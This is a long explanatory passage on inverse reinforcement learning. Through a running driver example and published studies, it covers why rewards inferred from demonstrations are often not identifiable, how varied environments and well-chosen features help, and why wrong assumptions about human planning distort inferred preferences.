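With 100 junctions and three turns at each, the reward has 300 numbers. The turn probabilities at each junction add up to 1, so knowing the policy perfectly gives only 200 independent constraints and leaves 100 numbers free. Setting every v(s) to zero gives log π(a | s), the reward that turned a planner into a behavioural clone. The last term of the formula depends on the old dynamics, so a reward can fit perfectly on the old map and fail on a new one.

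A reward based on minutes and tolls can't represent the reshaped reward in the example. To take 3 off the reward for the five-minute left road, we would have to lower the weight on minutes by 0.6, which would also take 9 off the reward for the fifteen-minute right road. A short list of shared features can therefore rule out many rewards before anyone records a trip.

Demonstrations also don't determine the rewards of places the person could not reach, such as a road behind a locked gate. But if she could have taken a road and avoided it, that is evidence about its reward.

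Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also consider a variable that changes independently of the person's actions and of everything else in the model, such as the weather. They prove that no number of experts in different environments is then enough to recover the full reward. The driver may hate rain, but her choice of road can't show how much, because it has no effect on whether it rains. This doesn't matter until she gets an option such as waiting for the rain to stop. An engineer can still learn how much more she dislikes an exposed road when it rains, because she can choose a sheltered one.

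### Planning with all the weights that fit

A feature absent from the training data is an extreme case of one that never varied. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer who writes a reward for a mobile robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The engineer considers only dirt, grass and the target, but the robot later encounters lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour on the training map. A robot that treats the written reward as final may drive through the lava because the engineer never thought to penalise it.

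Their remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence about what the engineer wants. The robot first calculates the feature totals, φ̃, that it would collect on the training map by following the written reward. It then assigns probabilities to possible true weights:

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is how plausible the weights seemed beforehand, and β is how good the engineer is at designing rewards. Z(w) corrects for weights that would give any behaviour a high reward. In one version of the method, this is equivalent to running maximum-entropy IRL on β imaginary demonstrations with totals φ̃, so the same calculation works for recorded human behaviour. No route on the training map includes lava, so the evidence doesn't change the probabilities of different lava weights.

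The robot then samples many sets of weights and looks for the route with the best worst-case reward across the samples. Some samples contain a heavy penalty for lava, so the robot goes around it. In the experiments, the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. The cautious robot entered the lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. This was also true when the robot had no lava feature and instead received 50 raw measurements of each cell, although the task became much harder when a classifier trained on the familiar terrains processed the measurements first.

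Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested features that varied together in training. Two sensors identified the terrain correctly on the training map, so the engineer's reward could have relied on either one. On the test map, one sensor classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. The cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors identified.

Worst-case planning needs a reference point for measuring rewards, and the choice of reference can change the plan. Suppose a car has to choose between roads C and D for the driver, and the engineer knows only that one of the three sets of weights from choice 1 is correct. Compared with C, D is better by 0.5 under the weights in the top row and worse by 1 and 2.5 under the others. If the car measures rewards relative to C, then C always scores 0 and D scores −2.5 at worst, so the car takes C. If it measures them relative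 to D, then D always scores 0 and C scores −0.5 at worst, so it takes D. The researchers had the best results when they used the average feature totals from training as the reference. For the driver, those are her average minutes and tolls at choice 1, and they lead the car to take C.

Caution is less useful to a machine that has to predict the driver, because the worst case doesn't show which road she will take. The machine can only report that the probability of D ranges from 8% to 62% across the three sets of weights, or average the probabilities if it has grounds for saying how likely each set is. Caution can also make a machine avoid unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava, and they suggest asking the designer about the uncertain weights.

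### What other environments add

An engineer who can influence what people demonstrate may be able to remove the ambiguity. Amin and colleagues model a person whose general preferences stay the same while the task changes. For example, a driver may park in one task and merge in another, but want to be courteous in both. The machine is given the reward for each task and has to learn the general preferences.

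If the machine can design the tasks, it can find these preferences by binary search. In every state, the person chooses between staying and moving to a reference state worth 0. If she stays, her own reward for the state plus the known task reward must be at least 0. Changing the task reward and repeating the demonstration halves the remaining range for all the states at once. If each of her rewards is known to lie between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations narrow each range to about 0.002. The search requires complete control over the tasks and a person who chooses perfectly and reveals her choice in every state, so it is closer to a proof of what is possible than a practical method.

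In the other version of the problem, tasks arrive in any order, and the person gives a demonstration only when the machine's policy is worse than hers by more than a tolerance ε. The machine keeps track of the weights that remain possible by enclosing them in an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, and plans with the weights at its centre. Each correction rules out the half of the ellipsoid on the wrong side of the centre, and the machine fits a new ellipsoid around the rest. With d features, it makes at most

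2d(d + 1) · log(4√d / ε)

mistakes, however many states there are. If ε is 0.1, on a scale where the person's own reward gives each policy a value between −1 and 1, the limit is 48 mistakes for 2 features and about 48,000 for 64.

This result limits mistakes but doesn't guarantee that the machine will find the correct weights. If the same task keeps recurring, the machine can copy the first demonstration and learn nothing more. A car that drives the same commute every day may make no mistakes for years and still have no basis for predicting what the driver wants when the roads change.

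Observing the same preferences in two environments can be enough to recover the reward up to a constant, as Cao and colleagues prove for noisily rational people. Their formula for the reward has to give the same answer in both environments:

log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γE₁[v₁(s′)] = log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γE₂[v₂(s′)]

With 100 junctions and three turns, this gives 300 equations for 200 unknown values. Rolland and colleagues give an exact test of whether the environments differ enough. Engineers build a matrix from both sets of dynamics and calculate its rank, the number of independent equations. The reward is identifiable up to a constant only if the rank is 199, one less than the number of unknowns. If the two environments are identical, the rank can't exceed 100. Rolland and colleagues warn that the test can mislead when engineers have only estimated the dynamics, because tiny errors can make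 equations look independent when they aren't.

Restricting the reward to a few features makes identification easier, and Rolland and colleagues extend their test to this case. With two reward weights, a single environment gives 300 equations in only 102 unknowns, the 100 values and the two weights. One town can therefore be enough if its roads offer sufficiently different trade-offs between minutes and tolls. The driver's choices 1 and 2 offered such trade-offs without any change in the dynamics.

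Many predictions also don't require the exact weights. Suppose the driver's log still contains only choice 1, and the new setting is a road that saves 9 minutes for $2. The three sets of weights that gave widely different predictions for D predict that she takes this road on 71%, 69% and 67% of trips. The error is small because the new trade is almost the same as the one in choice 1.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 paper gives a geometric version of both points, which Villin and colleagues summarise. Each environment has a set of directions in which the weights can change without affecting behaviour there. The angles between two environments' sets measure how different the environments are for learning rewards. If the largest angle is small, a reward learned in one environment transfers well to the other, even though neither environment identifies it. If the second angle is large, demonstrations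 from both environments together lead to a reward that transfers to any dynamics. The smallest angle is uninformative because adding a constant to the reward does not affect behaviour in either environment. Some pairs of environments differ too much for direct transfer but not enough for their combined demonstrations to determine the reward.

Hao and colleagues, whose method estimates the reward and the new behaviour together, instead assume a normalisation that selects one of the many rewards that fit. It fixes the average reward in each state under a chosen policy, for example by setting the reward of one action to zero everywhere. Their guarantees concern transfer of this selected reward. If the person's real reward differs from it by a shaping term, more data will bring the estimate closer to the selected reward and not to the real one. How far the estimate can be trusted in a new environment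 therefore depends largely on the modeller's reason for choosing that normalisation.

Their guarantees also require the old data to cover the situations that matter in the new environment. If the driver will spend 10% of her time in a kind of traffic that makes up 0.1% of the log, that traffic is 100 times as common in the new setting as in the log, and the constants in the theory grow with this ratio. A large log can therefore contain little useful data for a particular new setting.

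### A test with varied training environments

Villin and colleagues separate these problems in a single error bound for linear rewards. After n demonstrations from a set of training environments, their method's loss of value in a new environment P is, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, at most

d\*d_U / n + g(P)B²

Here d_U is the number of independent directions in the weights that at least one training environment can reveal, and d\* is a related quantity that also accounts for chance in the dynamics. This part of the error shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other part is a bias that depends on g(P), which measures how strongly behaviour in the new environment responds to directions that no training environment can reveal, and on B, the largest permitted length of the weight vector. More demonstrations from the same environments don't reduce this bias. For a driver observed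 only at choice 1, sampling error in the 73.1% contributes to the first part, and the gap between 8% and 62% at choice 2 comes from the bias.

They also developed an active method that chooses where to request each demonstration. It estimates how sensitive behaviour in each available environment is to each direction in the weights, then picks the environment that would add the most to the information already collected. Another trip at choice 1 would add nothing about the direction that is still undetermined, but a trip at choice 2 would add a great deal because the competing weights lead to very different predictions there.

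The main experiment used the random problems described earlier, in which IRL from one environment did slightly worse than cloning after 100 demonstrations. The training dynamics were deterministic, while the 1,000 test environments involved chance.

The researchers generated four types of training set, each with ten environments, and reported losses on the 1,000 unseen environments for two of these types. They designed the "uniformly diverse" sets so that every pair of environments would differ by a similar amount, and the "arbitrarily diverse" sets so that some environments would be much more unusual than others. Each figure is the worst loss over the 1,000 unseen environments, averaged over 20 runs and multiplied by 100.

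| Method | Training environments used | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Robust imitation (RIME) | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| IRL, taking each environment in turn | All ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, active after an initial rotation | Chosen by the method | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| IRL, active from the start | Chosen by the method | 2.86 | 12.63 |

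On the uniformly diverse sets, varied demonstrations mattered far more than learning a reward. IRL's loss was 18.18 with demonstrations from one environment and 3.15 when they rotated through the environments. Choosing the environments actively reduced it only a little further. RIME, which learns a single policy meant to work under many dynamics, had a loss of 4.91 with varied demonstrations, less than a third of IRL's loss from one environment. IRL still did better than RIME when both had varied demonstrations, probably in part because it had access to the test dynamics.

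On the arbitrarily diverse sets, rotation had a loss of 19.59, almost the same as that of a clone trained in one environment, while active selection reduced the loss to 12.63. If most of the available environments contain the same information, most of the demonstrations collected by rotation are redundant. Active selection concentrated on environments that transferred well to the others and on the most isolated one. Even so, its loss was more than four times as high as on the uniformly diverse sets.

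The names of the sets are a poor guide to how varied they were. The search that generated the uniformly diverse sets was meant to produce a second angle of 45 degrees between environments, but the average was only about 2 degrees, compared with about 33 degrees in the arbitrarily diverse sets. Every method had a higher loss on the arbitrarily diverse sets, although the angle alone would suggest they were better for learning a transferable reward. One possible reason is that the search created differences by redirecting transitions to the starting state, which may have made other states hard to reach and left little data about them. Comparing methods within each column is therefore more informative than comparing columns.

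All the rewards in this experiment used indicator features, with a separate weight for each of the 100 state–action pairs. The experiment therefore separates the effect of varied data from the effect of good features, so it complements studies in which IRL received exactly the right features. The results don't carry over directly to a reward with only two weights to learn, one on minutes and one on tolls. Villin and colleagues did not test how much a short list of features would have reduced the need for varied environments.

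They also tested the active method on sets of 100 mazes, each a 7-by-7 grid with three rewarded goals. Without an initial rotation, it performed as well with 20 demonstrations as rotation did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that no reachable cell was worth more than another. A demonstration can therefore be informative even when the demonstrator cannot succeed.

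Engineers may have to decide which demonstrations to collect before they see any. Villin and colleagues tested this by choosing all the environments in advance. On the arbitrarily diverse sets, the best version had a loss of 12.64, almost the same as the active method's. But in the mazes, choosing in advance did worse than simple rotation, so it seems safer to collect some demonstrations first and use them to decide where to collect the next ones.

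## What happens when a feature is missing, and where can features come from?

Well-chosen demonstrations can determine the weights on minutes and tolls, but they don't show whether the driver cares about anything else. If she cares about something the designer left out, the fitting method attributes its influence to minutes and tolls.

### A preference for lit roads

Suppose a lit road is worth +1 to the driver, and her other weights are still −0.2 per minute and −0.5 per dollar. Of the four roads in her log, only the toll roads B and D have street lights. On choice 1, B saves 10 minutes, costs $2 and has lights, so its advantage over A is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, and she takes it on 88% of trips. On choice 2, D's advantage over C is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, so she takes it on half of trips.

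A designer who hasn't thought about street lights looks for a cost per minute, a, and a cost per dollar, b, that explain these percentages:

10a − 2b = 2
5a − 4b = 0

The fitted weights are about −0.27 per minute and −0.33 per dollar, which make the driver seem more impatient and less bothered by tolls than she is. They imply that she will pay $48 to save an hour, while her real weights imply $24.

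The fitted weights reproduce both percentages exactly, so the log contains no sign of an error. The error appears when the town opens a toll road that costs $3 and is 10 minutes faster than an unlit free road.

| New toll road | Predicted share of trips | True share of trips |
|---|---|---|
| Without lights | 84% | 62% |
| With lights | 84% | 82% |

If the new road has lights, the prediction is nearly right, because tolls and lights go together there as they did in the log. Omitting lights causes large errors only when that relationship changes. Testing on held-out trips from the old roads can't detect the problem, and collecting ten times as many trips there would only estimate the wrong weights more precisely. A clone that scores each road by its minutes and toll would make the same mistake. Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias.

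Observing trips under different lighting does help. Suppose the lamps on B fail for a month and her share of trips on B drops from 88% to 73%, although B's minutes and toll haven't changed. No weights on minutes and tolls can explain both figures, so the designer knows that a feature is missing. If the designer then adds a lighting feature with weight c, the trips with broken lamps give a third equation, 10a − 2b = 1, and solving the three equations gives the true values, a = 0.2, b = 0.5 and c = 1.

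### What makes a feature well chosen

A feature is useful only if it affects the person's choices, as lighting does here. The colour of the road signs presumably doesn't. The feature also has to keep its meaning in the new setting. "Has a toll booth" would have predicted the driver's choices well in the old town, where toll roads had street lights, but it is misleading in a town where toll roads are dark. The engineer must also be able to measure the feature in the new setting. Knowing that the driver values lighting at +1 doesn't help if the new town has no record of which roads have lamps. Finally, the feature has to vary separately from the others in the demonstrations. Otherwise its weight can't be determined, like the weight on lava for a robot trained on dirt and grass.

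Including every measurement that might matter leads to the opposite error, too much variance. If the log covers 20 pairs of roads and the designer lists 30 features, some set of weights will almost always fit every pair exactly, including coincidences such as a few extra trips on a road that happens to have many petrol stations. The model may then predict that the driver will seek out petrol stations in the next town.

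### Building and selecting features automatically

Even a complete list of relevant measurements may not be enough, because a linear reward can't make the effect of one feature depend on another. Suppose speeding is worth +1 to a driver, except near police cars, where it is worth −1. A single weight on speeding can't take both values. A separate weight on nearby police doesn't help, since it applies equally whether she speeds or not. The designer needs a combined feature that equals 1 only when she is speeding near the police. Weights of +1 on speeding and −2 on the combined feature then give the right rewards.

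*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) automates the search for such combinations with an algorithm called FIRL. The designer supplies a large collection of simple components, such as speeds, lanes and distances to other vehicles. The algorithm first finds a reward that explains the demonstrations while staying close to what its current features can express. It then builds a decision tree that reproduces this reward from the components. Each path through the tree is a logical conjunction, such as "fast and near a police car", and becomes a feature for the next round. The algorithm drops components that the tree doesn't use.

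The researchers tested the learned rewards on a stretch of simulated motorway that was not in the training data. These are the results for a "lawful" driver, who avoids speeding in the right-hand lane.

| Method | Wrong actions | Distance from the expert's feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| MMPBoost, starting from a relevant speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
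| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 |
| Random baseline | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.05 |

Abbeel and Ng's method had worked well on gridworlds when given exactly the right features. Here it did little better than the random baseline and, like maximum margin planning, drove at close to the lowest speed. MMPBoost extends maximum margin planning by training classifiers to distinguish the demonstrated path from the best path under the current reward, then adding these classifiers as features. In its standard form, it did no better than the linear version. Levine and colleagues attribute this to the number of irrelevant features, which MMPBoost cannot discard.

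MMPBoost improved when it started with a speed feature known to be relevant. It then chose nearly as many correct actions as FIRL and matched the expert's average speed, but it sometimes sped in the right-hand lane. The percentage of correct actions is therefore a weak test of whether a method has found the right features, because a method with the wrong ones may make mistakes only in rare situations. The comparison didn't include a behavioural clone.

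FIRL has a weakness of its own, which is that it assumes the demonstrator acts optimally. If a driver makes mistakes, the algorithm builds features to justify them. In a follow-up paper, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, combined noisy rationality with a reward that can be any smooth function of the features. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. Here the inputs are feature values and the outputs are rewards. Before the algorithm sees any demonstrations, the correlation between the rewards of two states with features x and x′ is

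exp(−½ Σₖ λₖ(xₖ − x′ₖ)²)

λₖ measures the relevance of feature k. If λₖ is 1, two states that differ by 1 on that feature alone have a correlation of 0.61, and a difference of 3 reduces this to 0.01. If λₖ is 0, the feature has no effect on the reward. The algorithm fits the rewards and the relevances together, favouring simple functions and values that make the demonstrations probable. A penalty pushes unneeded relevances towards zero.

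One test used 32-by-32 grids scattered with coloured objects. The true reward was positive near objects of both of two particular colours, negative near the first colour alone, and zero elsewhere, so the other colours were irrelevant. With 16 or more demonstrated paths of eight steps each, the Gaussian-process reward led to behaviour as good as the true reward did, including on new grids, and it continued to do well as the number of irrelevant colours grew. Linear maximum-entropy IRL did worse throughout. A penalty that favours small weights helped, but the linear reward still couldn't represent the combination of colours.

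The other test used a simulated motorway with the police rule described above. On the training roads, with distances divided into discrete steps, the new method did only modestly better than FIRL and linear maximum entropy, but on new roads it did far better. Levine and colleagues conclude that the older methods had learned a reasonable reward for the training roads but expressed it through the wrong features. The fitted weights that ignored street lights had the same fault. The new method also learned the police rule about as well from human demonstrations as from simulated ones.

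These results don't count against linear rewards in general. The researchers deliberately chose tasks that are hard for linear methods. They expect linear maximum-entropy IRL to perform comparably when someone already knows good features, but say this is often difficult to ensure in practice.

Features can also come from a standard list of candidates, from which only the useful ones are kept. The candidates in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) are every state variable, its square, and the product of every pair. Four state variables give 14 candidates. A policy that matches the expert's averages on all of them also matches the mean and covariance of the states the expert visits.

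The algorithm chooses among the candidates by first estimating how common each state is in the demonstrations. It multiplies these estimates along each trajectory to get a rough probability for the trajectory. Under noisy rationality, the logarithm of a trajectory's probability is a linear function of its feature totals. The algorithm therefore tests how strongly each candidate's total is related to that logarithm, keeps the highest-scoring candidates, and learns their weights with maximum-entropy IRL.

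The selected features were compared with several alternatives on three standard control problems. Reinforcement-learning policies provided 100 or 200 demonstrations for each problem. The figures are average true rewards over ten test runs, and higher is better.

| Features | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −468 | 8 | −500 |
| Randomly chosen candidates | −847 | 8 | −500 |
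| Hand-picked by the researchers | −214 | 93 | −500 |
| All candidates | −221 | 115 | −132 |
| Automatically selected | −217 | 455 | −135 |
| Benchmark trained on the true reward | −157 | 500 | −74 |

The hand-picked features failed on two of the three problems, even though the researchers knew the tasks and refined their choices by trial and error. This suggests that a designer's judgement is not a reliable source of features, at least for balancing poles and swinging pendulums. Selecting among the candidate features gave clearly higher rewards than using them all only on CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright. On the other two problems the rewards were almost the same, although with the selected features the states visited were closer to the expert's.

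The tests changed the starting conditions but not the dynamics. The selection method would also work poorly on the driver's log, because it scores each candidate by its association with the demonstrations. If every toll road has lights, a "toll road" feature and a "lit road" feature receive the same score, so the algorithm can't use the score to select the one that will still matter in the next town.

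### Asking the person for the missing feature

Automatic methods can combine and select only the measurements they receive. If nobody has recorded which roads have lamps, these methods cannot recover the lighting from minutes and tolls. An alternative is to detect that the list of features is incomplete and ask the person for help.

A robot can detect a missing feature using β, the consistency parameter in noisy rationality. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) estimates β along with the weights, instead of fixing it, and uses it to measure how well the robot's features explain what a person does. A high estimate means that some set of weights makes the person's behaviour look sensible, so the robot updates its reward as usual. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature.

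When the person corrects a robot arm by pushing it, the estimate depends on how efficient the push was:

β̂ ∝ 1 / (‖a‖² − ‖a\*‖²)

Here a is the person's push, and a\* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. Suppose those features are the height of the robot's hand and the angle of the cup it is carrying, and someone pushes the hand sideways, away from a laptop. The push has a squared force of 25, but a push with a squared force of 1 would have changed the height and angle by the same amount. The difference of 24 makes the estimate low, which suggests that the person was trying to change something else. If a\* had a squared force of 24, the difference would be 1 and the estimate would be 24 times as high.

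This test can miss the kind of omission that affected the driver. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), which developed this use of confidence, acknowledges that an incomplete model may still explain a person's input fairly well, so the robot mistakes the effect of the missing feature for slight noise. The weights on minutes and tolls explained the driver's log perfectly until the lamps failed. The method also can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people act. For example, the model may explain the choices of a driver who misreads a toll sign as poorly as those of one who cares about street lights.

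Once the robot has detected that a feature is missing, the person can teach it with *feature traces*, which are sequences of states along which the feature's value decreases. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) uses these traces to teach features separately from the reward. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, the person places the robot's hand directly above the laptop and then moves the hand steadily away. The person doesn't have to assign any numbers, because the order of the states is enough.

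A trace with 31 states, about the average in the experiments, provides 465 ordered pairs. The researchers train a small neural network φ on these pairs with the formula

P(s ranks above s′) = exp φ(s) / (exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′))

This is the noisy rationality model for two options, with the feature in place of the reward. An extra term in the training objective encourages the feature to have the same high value at the start of every trace and the same low value at the end. The robot adds the finished feature to its list and learns a linear weight for it from demonstrations or corrections. Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, presents the method as a compromise between neural rewards, which need more data than an ordinary user can supply, and hand-written feature lists, which are never complete in practice.

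Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a seven-joint robot arm. Simple features, such as height above the table, needed only about four traces from an expert. They collected 40 traces, instead of the usual 20, for a version of the laptop feature that had to work with the laptop in a new place. They then compared rewards built on taught features with a neural-network reward trained by maximum-entropy IRL, using 10,000 arm positions across the robot's whole reach, many of them far from the training data.

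| What the robot had to learn | Features taught by an expert | Features taught by novices |
|---|---|---|
| One feature missing from a known list | Closer to the true reward than the neural network | Closer to the true reward than the neural network |
| Every feature, from scratch | Closer to the true reward, with the clearest gains for two or three features | No reliable advantage |

The novices taught their features with a mouse in a simulator, because the pandemic prevented tests on the real arm. The neural network had expert demonstrations from the physical robot, which put the novices at a disadvantage. Even so, the last result suggests that errors in several taught features can accumulate until the method loses its advantage. There were only 12 novices, all with technical backgrounds.

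The researchers also told the participants which feature to teach. People may find it harder to identify a feature that they respond to but have never put into words. The driver could report that she likes lit roads only if she had noticed this preference. An abstract feature such as comfort may be hard to demonstrate even for someone who knows it matters.

### Features and rewards written by language models

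A language model can suggest features that the person hasn't named. *Masked IRL*, the robot-arm project described earlier, used one to pick out the relevant inputs to a neural reward. Other methods use the model to write new features as code. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024), the system fits weights to its current features, then gives a language model a demonstration and the current reward and prompts it to identify the missing feature. The model writes code to compute that feature, and the system adds it to the list, fits the weights again, and compares the new predictions with the demonstrations. It can repeat this if several features are missing.

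*ELEMENTAL* (2024) uses a similar cycle with a model that takes both images and text. The model writes the feature code, and IRL fits linear weights. The model then receives the demonstrator's average feature values, the learned weights and the feature values of the learned behaviour. If the learned behaviour's values differ substantially from the demonstrator's, the model revises its list of features. In one example, the demonstration scored 0.94 for uprightness, yet the fitted weight on uprightness was −0.107. Such weights may therefore not reflect the demonstrator's preferences, even when the features have sensible names.

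Maximum-entropy IRL can match the totals of the listed features whether or not the list is complete, so comparing those totals would not have exposed the missing street lights. To find the omission, the designer would have to compare something outside the list, such as the demonstrator's share of trips on B before and after the lamps failed.

In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) drop the linear form and have a language model write the whole reward as a Python program. The system gives the model examples of expert and random behaviour, and the model writes several candidate programs. The system scores each program on how well it gives high rewards to expert states and low rewards to the others. It then gives the model a program, along with states the program rewarded incorrectly, and the model writes a corrected version. The system keeps the best programs and repeats the process.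 In some experiments it also trains an agent on the best reward and adds the agent's behaviour to the negative examples, which exposes rewards that an agent can exploit.

On 20 tasks in BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms, doors and objects, eight expert demonstrations were enough for the programs to separate expert states from negative ones perfectly in held-out data. Sapora and colleagues trained agents on the learned rewards and compared them with agents trained on the true reward and agents trained with GAIL, the imitation method that relies on a classifier. The table shows success rates for some of the tasks.

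| Task | True reward | GRACE, 8 demonstrations per task | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Open the matching door | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| Several tasks with one reward | 95% | 92% | 31% |

The large saving in demonstrations probably comes from the language model's general knowledge of what tasks such as opening doors involve. The result for the matching door also shows that a program can classify every held-out state correctly and still be much less useful than the true reward for training an agent. On some tasks, the researchers improved training by asking the model to add rewards for partial progress.

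GRACE performed less well when states were long lists of numbers. On a simulated humanoid robot, its agents scored between 5,800 and 5,950, compared with about 6,500 for GAIL with 200 demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder-30B, interpreted these lists poorly, so more capable models may do better.

The main experiments provide little evidence about new settings. Most of the test data came from the same tasks as the training data. The language model was unlikely to have seen three of the BabyAI tasks in public code, but the researchers still supplied demonstrations of them. In the closest thing to a transfer test, the researchers learned rewards from recordings of people setting timers and operating a stopwatch on Android phones, then trained agents on matching tasks in a phone simulator. They didn't test the rewards on a task that nobody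 had demonstrated or after a change in the dynamics.

The BabyAI rewards also served a simpler purpose than a model of the driver. They mainly had to identify completed tasks, since the only positive examples were the final states of the demonstrations. A model of the driver has to estimate how much the driver values one desirable thing compared with another.

A language model might help most in her case by suggesting lighting as a feature before any lamp fails, because many people prefer lit roads at night. The designer would then know to record which roads have lamps. But if the log still contains only choices 1 and 2, adding this feature leaves two equations for three unknown weights. To learn how much she values lighting, the designer still needs to see her choose when a toll road is dark or a free road is lit.

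## What happens when people do not pursue the reward as the model assumes?

A reward that includes every feature the driver cares about can still get the wrong weights if she doesn't pursue it in the way the model assumes. The noisy rationality model assumes that she knows every road, looks ahead to the end of each route, and makes mistakes only at random. If she makes any other kind of mistake, the fitting method can account for it only by changing the weights.

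### How mistakes turn into preferences

Suppose the driver has a third regular trip, on a free road that takes 30 minutes. A new bypass, also free, would take 20. With her weights of −0.2 per minute and −0.5 per dollar, she would take the bypass on 88% of trips if she knew about it, but she has never heard of it, so she never takes it. If the log contains equal numbers of her three trips, the best-fitting weights become +0.085 per minute and +0.075 per dollar, which wrongly imply that she enjoys both driving and paying tolls.

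These weights fit badly. They predict that she takes road B on 33% of trips, but she takes it on 73%. A designer who notices this may conclude that a feature is missing and add one for the bypass. The weights on minutes and tolls then return to their true values, and the bypass gets a large negative weight. The model now fits every trip, but it treats her not knowing about the bypass as disliking it. If a friend tells her about the bypass, she will start using it, although the model predicts that she never will.

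Habit can cause an error that doesn't show up in the fit. Suppose the toll on B rises from $2 to $6. According to her weights, her share of trips on B should fall from 73% to 27%, but it stays at 73% because she no longer thinks about the choice. The designer now has two equations, 10a − 2b = 1 and 10a − 6b = 1, which give a = 0.1 and b = 0, so she appears not to care about tolls.

Short-sightedness can even reverse the sign of an inferred weight. At the fork in the new town, the left road is 10 minutes shorter but leads to the $8 bridge or the slow detour, while the whole route on the right is free. If she compares only the next stretch of road, she turns left on 88% of trips, and once at the river she takes the bridge 95% of the time. Under a model that assumes she planned the whole route, these choices look like a preference for tolls, and weights of −0.052 per minute and +0.146 per dollar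 reproduce them exactly.

Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in an essay on IRL with wrong models of people, describe similar mistakes about what people can do, what they know and what they are planning. For example, IRL may infer that someone who walks to a café that has already closed wanted a walk, or that someone who keeps forgetting a password enjoys resetting it.

### Separating a goal from a way of planning

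The short-sighted driver's choices have several other explanations. In the table, a planner is the driver's way of turning a reward into actions, including any mistakes she makes. Every row gives the same probabilities for her choices at the fork and the river.

| Her planner | Weight per minute | Weight per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Looks one road ahead and favours the better option | −0.2 | −0.5 |
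| Looks ahead to the destination and favours the better option | −0.052 | +0.146 |
| Looks one road ahead and favours the worse option | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Ignores the reward and follows fixed habits | 0 | 0 |

Changing the toll would distinguish the first row from the second but not from the third, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves every choice the same on any road. The last row can also fit any behaviour if her habits specify what she does in every situation.

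*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, since the planner can ignore the reward and output the behaviour. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help identify her reward, because the planner can specify what she does in those too.

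An obvious response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward. Their argument that this doesn't solve the problem has three steps:

1. Any planner and reward that explain the behaviour can be turned into the behaviour by a short program, which runs the planner on the reward. The behaviour is therefore not much more complex than its simplest explanation.
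2. Another short program can turn the behaviour into a useless explanation. One example is a planner that ignores a reward of zero. Another is a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, combined with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. These explanations are therefore close to the simplest possible.
3. Reversing the signs of the true planner and reward adds almost no length, so simplicity can't rule out the opposite of what the person wants.

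They also argue that the true explanation is probably more complex than the useless ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. For instance, it would have to account for why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is a conjecture, because nobody can write down the true explanation and measure its complexity. But the third step is enough to show that a machine can't determine from simplicity alone whether to pursue a goal or its opposite.

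One of their examples is a poker player who calls a bet with a strong hand that only one unlikely hand would beat. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call. Watching her in other games would help an ordinary observer tell which one she is pursuing, but only because they already assume a lot about how people think.

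Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and can't be learned from observation. IRL methods avoid the problem by assuming in advance how the person plans. Using a short list of features also helps, since a reward based only on minutes and tolls can't usually assign a value of 1 to whatever the driver does. Its weights could still be zero or have the wrong signs, though, and only the assumption about how she plans rules out those explanations.

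More data would not remove the need for this assumption. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, shows this with what he calls the easy goal inference problem. The problem is to find any reasonable description of what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano considers it wide open in general, although he thinks simple models of human error are adequate in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another.

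### Predicting the driver and knowing what she wants

If the short-sighted driver's true weights are −0.2 and −0.5, the model that treats her as far-sighted and liking tolls is wrong about her goal, even though it predicts her choices perfectly until the toll changes.

| Bridge toll | Trips on which she takes the bridge | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
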